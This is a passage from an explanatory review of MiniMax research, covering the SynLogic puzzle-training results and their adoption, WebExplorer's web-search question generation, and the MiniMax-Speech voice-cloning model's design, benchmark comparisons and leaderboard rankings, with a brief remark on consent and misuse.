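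This is stronger evidence of transfer than SynLogic's, although 7 of the 20 points came from imitation, so the model may have picked up some of its teacher's general working habits. Maniparambil and colleagues also found that, on the maths problems, ordinary reinforcement learning led to longer chains of calculating and checking, but the model proposed tentative ideas 70 percent less often and backtracked 80 percent less often. The extra reward restored some of the tentative ideas and backtracking. Phrases such as "recheck" became more common during SynLogic's training, but Liu and colleagues started from base models, which had no habits learned from a teacher to lose.

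Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, got less encouraging results from a 4B base model. They trained separate copies on 5,000 samples each of maths, science, puzzles, or "knights and knaves" problems, a logic task about truth-tellers and liars. All four copies improved on MATH500:

| Training data | MATH500, first step | MATH500, last step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 40.6 | 66.3 | +25.7 |
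| Knights and knaves | 36.4 | 60.6 | +24.2 |
| Science | 41.8 | 62.6 | +20.8 |
| Puzzles | 40.2 | 58.4 | +18.2 |

Training on multiple-choice science questions improved maths slightly more than training on puzzles did, so the last row doesn't prove that puzzles teach maths. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier training already included a lot of maths, and that further training on almost anything helps the model apply it.

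The science results need similar caution. On GPQA, puzzle training raised the score from 10.7 to 29.2 percent, about twice the gain from maths training. But GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. A model that starts well below that is probably failing to give usable answers, and much of the gain may come from learning to give them.

The benefit disappeared once the model had proper maths training. In a separate evaluation, a maths-only model scored 82.8 percent. Training it further on puzzles lowered its score to 78.8, and training on puzzles before maths gave 79.7. Knights and knaves puzzles made almost no difference, whether they came before or after maths. Yang and colleagues didn't test mixing puzzles with maths in this comparison, so their result doesn't contradict SynLogic's, but it is a reason not to train on puzzles as a separate stage.

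The puzzles in that experiment came from Enigmata, a rival collection with 36 task types. *Enigmata* (Chen et al., 2025) reports benefits on AIME and GPQA Diamond. But Maniparambil and colleagues point out that Enigmata's training included maths problems, so it is hard to tell how much the puzzles contributed.

SLR, another rival generator, makes puzzles in which the solver sees examples, such as descriptions of trains going east or west, and has to find the rule that separates them. In most of SynLogic's tasks, by contrast, the solver knows the rules and works out what follows from them. Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, doubled the accuracy of Llama-3-8B on their own benchmark by training it on puzzles of increasing difficulty, and they also report gains on GPQA. They list SynLogic as having no way to scale difficulty, which is hard to reconcile with its adjustable settings.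 Their claim that it has no curriculum is better supported, since Liu and colleagues trained on fixed sets of puzzles and mentioned gradually increasing the difficulty as a possibility for later.

These experiments support a narrower claim than the one SynLogic's team set out to test. Puzzle training can improve maths in models that have had little reinforcement learning, and when mixed with maths and code, it can improve logic without hurting other skills. Nobody has yet shown that puzzle training adds much outside logic to a model that is already training on plenty of maths.

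### Who uses SynLogic?

Liu and colleagues published the paper in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the model has an MIT licence, its weights and training data are public, and the dataset's documentation is sparse. In the second half of 2025, MiniMax's *SynLogic* collection on Hugging Face showed 766 recent downloads of the dataset and 80 to 121 of each of the three models.

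Prime Intellect, an American company, used SynLogic to help train INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model released in late 2025. The model's reinforcement learning covered maths, code, science, logic, web research and software engineering. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, adapted all 11,600 logic problems, which cover 29 tasks, and their verifiers from SynLogic. By comparison, they used 21,200 maths problems.

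They also selected puzzles by difficulty in a way that suits GRPO-style training better than fixed limits do. Before training, they had a small model attempt each puzzle 16 times and used its success rate to filter out unsuitable ones. During training, they discarded any problem for which INTELLECT-3's answers were all right or all wrong. Their report shows that another developer found SynLogic useful enough to adopt, but not how much it helped, because it doesn't include a version of the model trained without the puzzles.

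### WebExplorer: generating web-search questions

Junteng Liu, SynLogic's first author and a doctoral student in Hong Kong, became a research intern at MiniMax in February 2025. He is also first author of *WebExplorer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), and 12 of that paper's 15 authors are at MiniMax. *WebExplorer* describes a way to generate hard questions for training a model to search the web. A language model starts from a Wikipedia topic, searches and reads related pages, and writes a question whose answer depends on several of them. Over five rounds, it makes the question harder by removing clues or making them vaguer. In one example, "Manchester United" became "First Division giant". Claude Sonnet 4 answered 86.6 percent of the original questions correctly and 67.1 percent of the rewritten ones. Some of that drop could come from ambiguity, since a vaguer description may fit more than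 one answer.

The team made about 40,000 questions and used some of them to train an 8B model, first on examples of successful searches and then with GRPO. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, checked each answer against the known one. WebExplorer-8B scored 15.7 percent on the English version of BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, and 32.0 percent on the Chinese version. WebSailor-72B, nine times its size, scored lower on both, with 12.0 and 30.1 percent, but higher on GAIA, a test of general assistants, with 55.4 to WebExplorer's 50.0.

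## How does MiniMax-Speech clone a voice without a transcript, and how well?

The MiniMax-Speech paper describes a 32-language voice-cloning model that MiniMax sells as Speech-02. The model is trained on recordings of people speaking and the matching text, whereas V-Triune and SynLogic train models with rewards from a verifier.

### From a written sentence to sound

Suppose a user supplies an eight-second recording of a woman talking about the weather and wants to hear "The last train leaves at nine" in her voice.

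A tokenizer first splits the sentence into text tokens. A network called the speaker encoder condenses the voice in the recording into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has the same length however long the recording is.

A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes the vector and the text tokens and produces audio tokens one at a time. Each audio token covers a twenty-fifth of a second, so a two-second sentence needs about 50. Each one depends on those before it, which helps keep the rhythm and intonation consistent through the sentence.

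Those 50 tokens are only a coarse outline of the sound. A second model adds the detail by flow matching. It starts from random noise and, guided by the audio tokens and the voice vector, changes it in small steps into a full set of sound features. A decoder then turns these features into an audio waveform.

### Why train the speaker encoder with the Transformer?

Many voice-cloning systems use a speaker encoder trained for speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. Developers usually freeze this encoder while they train the rest of the system. But an encoder trained only to distinguish speakers can discard much of how they talk, and its training data may have covered only a few languages.

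MiniMax's team trained the encoder and the Transformer together. Training adjusts both to reduce errors in the Transformer's audio-token predictions, so the encoder learns to keep information that helps predict speech. The encoder is also trained on every language in the training data. The approach has a precedent in James Betker's open text-to-speech system TorToise, which the paper credits.

During training, the reference clip and the target clip must be different recordings of the same speaker. If the encoder were given the target clip itself, the easiest way to improve the Transformer's predictions would be to encode the target's words and timing in the vector. The Transformer would learn to rely on that information, which would be wrong in actual use because the words in the reference clip differ from the words to be spoken. Two different clips mainly have the voice in common, so the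 encoder has to learn to represent the voice.

### A stricter meaning of "zero-shot"

MiniMax calls voice cloning zero-shot when the model receives only a recording of the speaker, and one-shot when it also receives the transcript. This follows the usage for language models, where a zero-shot prompt contains only the task and a one-shot prompt adds a worked example. A recording with its transcript is a worked example of text turned into speech. Most speech researchers call both kinds of cloning zero-shot, meaning only that the system had no training on that speaker.

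Working without a transcript saves the user some effort and removes a source of mistakes. A transcribed example can also cause problems, because its words or language may clash with those of the new sentence, and it uses part of the length the Transformer can handle.

MiniMax-Speech can also do one-shot cloning, which uses both the voice vector and the worked example. The example lets the Transformer copy details of delivery that the vector has lost.

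### What Flow-VAE changes

The sound features in the later stages come from a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder that compresses audio *x* into features *z* and a decoder that rebuilds the audio from them. For each stretch of audio, the encoder outputs a distribution over possible features, *q*(*z*|*x*), rather than a single set.

Training a VAE involves a compromise. The decoder should rebuild the audio accurately, but the features should also stay close to a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. A penalty enforces the second aim:

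*D*ₖₗ( *q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *N*(0, *I*) )

The penalty measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the bell curve. It keeps the features orderly, which makes them easier for the flow matching model to generate, but it also limits how much detail they can carry.

Flow-VAE replaces the fixed bell curve with a distribution that the system learns:

*p*(*z*) = *N*( *f*(*z*); 0, *I* ) · |det ∂*f*/∂*z*|

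Here *f* is an invertible network, and the last factor corrects for how much it stretches or squeezes the space. If *f* doubled a single number, for example, the factor would be 2, and *z* would have a standard deviation of 0.5. A trained *f* can bend the space in more complicated ways. Only *f*(*z*) has to resemble the bell curve, so the features themselves are freer to fit the audio. *f* is separate from the flow matching model, despite the similar names.

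In the team's tests, Flow-VAE rebuilt recordings more accurately than an ordinary VAE. But it improved synthesized speech only slightly, so it probably contributes little to the system's overall performance.

### Emotions, described voices and professional clones

Because one vector represents the voice, the team could add three functions without retraining the main model.

To control emotion, MiniMax trained a small set of extra parameters for each emotion, using a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). When a user asks for an angry voice, for example, the system loads the set for anger. MiniMax later used the same technique in Speech 2.6 for Fluent LoRA, a feature that produces fluent speech in a speaker's voice even if their recording is halting or has a foreign accent.

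The second function creates a voice from a written description. A separate model turns the description into a voice vector, so no recording is needed.

Professional cloning is for users who have more audio of one speaker. It trains the vector itself, adjusting its numbers until the model reproduces that speaker as well as possible. The service then needs to store only that short list of numbers for each customer, not a separate copy of the model.

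### How accurate are the clones?

The team measured word error rate (WER) and speaker similarity (SIM). WER is the share of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong when it transcribes the synthetic speech, so lower is better. To compare the synthetic voice with the original, a speaker-verification network turns each into a vector. SIM is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, with a maximum of 1.

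The first test used the Chinese and English samples that ByteDance published with its own model, Seed-TTS. CosyVoice 2 is a model from Alibaba.

| System | Chinese WER (%) | Chinese SIM | English WER (%) | English SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | about 1.3 | about 0.75 | about 2.1 | about 0.73 |
| Seed-TTS, one-shot | 1.12 | 0.796 | 2.25 | 0.762 |
| CosyVoice 2, one-shot | 1.45 | 0.748 | 2.57 | 0.652 |
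| MiniMax-Speech, zero-shot | 0.83 | 0.783 | 1.65 | 0.692 |
| MiniMax-Speech, one-shot | 0.99 | 0.799 | 1.90 | 0.738 |

MiniMax-Speech had the lowest error rates in both Chinese and English. The paper also claims state-of-the-art similarity, but the model scored highest only in Chinese, by 0.003. In English, Seed-TTS scored 0.024 higher.

Some of the synthetic speech scored better than the real recordings, but those scores don't show that it sounds more natural than a human voice. Clean, regular speech may be easier for a speech recognizer to transcribe. Similarity can exceed the score for real recordings because the same person sounds different from one recording to the next, while a model may copy the sound of the reference clip, including the effect of the microphone.

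Adding a transcript made the cloned voice more similar to the original but the words slightly less accurate. The same trade-off appeared when cloned voices spoke a foreign language. One-shot cloning, which uses a transcript, stayed closer to the original voice but produced more word errors than zero-shot cloning. A plausible reason is that an example in Chinese leads the model to use Chinese pronunciation in, say, a Czech sentence. Zero-shot cloning looks like the better choice for dubbing, where the audience has to understand every word.

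### The comparison with ElevenLabs

For a wider test the team built its own dataset of 24 languages. MiniMax's *TTS-Multilingual-Test-Set* has 100 sentences per language and recordings of two speakers, one man and one woman, from Mozilla's public Common Voice collection. The team compared MiniMax-Speech with Multilingual v2, a model from the American company ElevenLabs. These are ten of the languages:

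| Language | MiniMax WER (%) | ElevenLabs WER (%) | MiniMax SIM | ElevenLabs SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 0.9 | 73.4 | 0.743 | 0.369 |
| Thai | 2.7 | 73.9 | 0.800 | 0.588 |
| Chinese | 2.3 | 16.0 | 0.780 | 0.677 |
| Japanese | 3.5 | 10.6 | 0.776 | 0.738 |
| English | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.756 | 0.613 |
| Spanish | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.762 | 0.615 |
| German | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.733 | 0.614 |
| Turkish | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.779 | 0.596 |
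| Czech | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.796 | 0.685 |
| Finnish | 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.835 | 0.759 |

MiniMax-Speech had the higher similarity in all 24 languages. The test used only two speakers per language, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance.

The results for word errors are less one-sided. ElevenLabs did better in 13 languages, most of them European, by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points. MiniMax did better in the other 11, though its lead in Arabic was only 0.001 percentage points. Its large leads were all in East and Southeast Asian languages. The two largest, in Vietnamese and Thai, are weak evidence of either system's quality because ElevenLabs doesn't list those languages among the ones Multilingual v2 supports. An average over all 24 languages would therefore make MiniMax look better than it should.

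Multilingual v2 was also an old rival. ElevenLabs had released it in August 2023, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*.

### Is the learned encoder better than a frozen one?

In announcing Speech-02, MiniMax said that training the encoder and Transformer together significantly improved quality. The paper tests this by replacing the learned encoder with a frozen speaker-verification network. In zero-shot cloning, the frozen network scored higher on similarity than the learned encoder (0.746 against 0.730) but produced more word errors.

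In this experiment, the learned encoder made speech clearer but did not make the voice more like the original. The frozen speaker-verification network may have had an advantage on similarity, because SIM is also computed with a speaker-verification network and the two probably rely on similar features. A listening test on the same two models could show whether people hear the difference. Either way, the experiment does not support the idea that joint training explains MiniMax-Speech's high similarity scores.

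### First place by two points

The paper's best-known claim is that Speech-02-HD, the higher-quality version of the product, took first place on the Speech Arena, a public leaderboard run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Listeners hear two clips of the same text without knowing which models made them, and choose one. As Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* explains, a statistical model converts the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, familiar from chess. On that scale, a lead of *d* points means that the higher-rated model should win this share of comparisons:

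*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In May 2025 Speech-02-HD ranked first with 1,153 points, while OpenAI's TTS-1 HD, a model from November 2023, had 1,151. A two-point lead corresponds to winning 50.3 percent of comparisons. The margin of error was 24 points either way, so the lead was too small to establish that listeners preferred MiniMax's model to OpenAI's.

More votes have not settled the matter. On a version of the leaderboard from summer 2026, Speech-02-HD had 1,109 points and TTS-1 HD 1,102, each with a margin of 12. (The drop from 1,153 does not mean that the model got worse, because ratings are relative to the other models on the board.)

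The main leaderboard also doesn't test cloning. It now compares each company's stock voices, so a company with pleasant voices has an advantage. Artificial Analysis has a separate leaderboard where every model clones the same reference voices.

### What MiniMax released, and who has used it

MiniMax's Hugging Face collection for the project contains the paper, an online demo and the multilingual test set, but no model weights. The test set's Creative Commons licence allows commercial use if users credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms.

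The test set has more users than V-Triune's dataset, with about 3,070 recent downloads around the start of 2026. Alibaba's Qwen team used ten of the test set's languages to compare Qwen3-TTS, its January 2026 model, with MiniMax-Speech and ElevenLabs. Versions of Qwen3-TTS had the highest voice similarity in all ten languages and the fewest word errors in six. MiniMax-Speech had the fewest word errors in Spanish and Japanese.

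Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists scores for nine of the languages. The best German result it lists is a WER of 0.45 percent, lower than either company's figure in MiniMax's original comparison. The site's figures warrant some caution, since it lists the best English result as 33 percent, almost certainly an error.

### Consent and misuse

The paper doesn't discuss consent, watermarking or the misuse of cloned voices. Those omissions matter more for this model than for one that needs an hour of studio recordings. According to Vapi's *MiniMax Speech 2.8* (2026), MiniMax's current speech models need about six to ten seconds of audio and no transcript, so a voicemail greeting could be enough. The clone can also speak languages that the person doesn't, and with Fluent LoRA it can speak them without the person's accent, so a listener can't rely on language or accent to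 spot a fake.

### Where does MiniMax's speech model rank now?

MiniMax's current model is Speech 2.8, from early 2026. Besides cloning voices, it can produce laughs, breaths and fillers such as "um", which MiniMax presents as a way to make speech less robotic. On the summer 2026 leaderboard for stock voices, its HD version was 11th of 92 models:

| Model | Rating | Price per million characters |
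|---|---|---|
| Simba 3.2 (Speechify) | 1,229 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (Google) | 1,212 | $18.30 |
| Eleven v3 (ElevenLabs) | 1,173 | $100 |
| Speech 2.8 HD (MiniMax) | 1,172 | $100 |
| Speech 2.8 Turbo (MiniMax) | 1,146 | $60 |
| Speech-02-HD (MiniMax) | 1,109 | $100 |
| TTS-1 HD (OpenAI) | 1,102 | $30 |
| Multilingual v2 (ElevenLabs) | 1,097 | $100 |

Speech 2.8 HD is clearly better than Speech-02-HD. Its 63-point lead means it should win about 59 percent of comparisons between the two. Simba 3.2 should beat Speech 2.8 HD about 58 percent of the time, and it costs a tenth as much. A million characters is roughly 20 hours of speech, so MiniMax charges about $5 an hour for its best version.

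The top of the leaderboard changes quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026) reported in June that an Alibaba model had taken first place, with only 24 points separating the top five. Later that summer, another Alibaba model led by two points, the same margin as MiniMax's in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 TTS Plus tops the competition*. The American company Cartesia has since announced that its Sonic-3.6 leads both the stock-voice and cloned-voice leaderboards, according to Compare the Cloud's *Sonic-3.6 takes both Artificial Analysis TTS leaderboard positions for Cartesia*.

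MiniMax did better in a ranking of cloned voices by Vapi, a company that sells voice-AI tools. On October 26, 2026, Speech 2.8 was fourth after 1,067 blind votes, and the older Speech-02-HD, which Vapi lists as Speech 2 HD, was fifth. The likely rank for Speech 2.8 ranges from first to seventh. The test covers only 20 customer-support prompts, all in English and at telephone quality, so it doesn't measure the Asian languages in which MiniMax had its largest leads over ElevenLabs.
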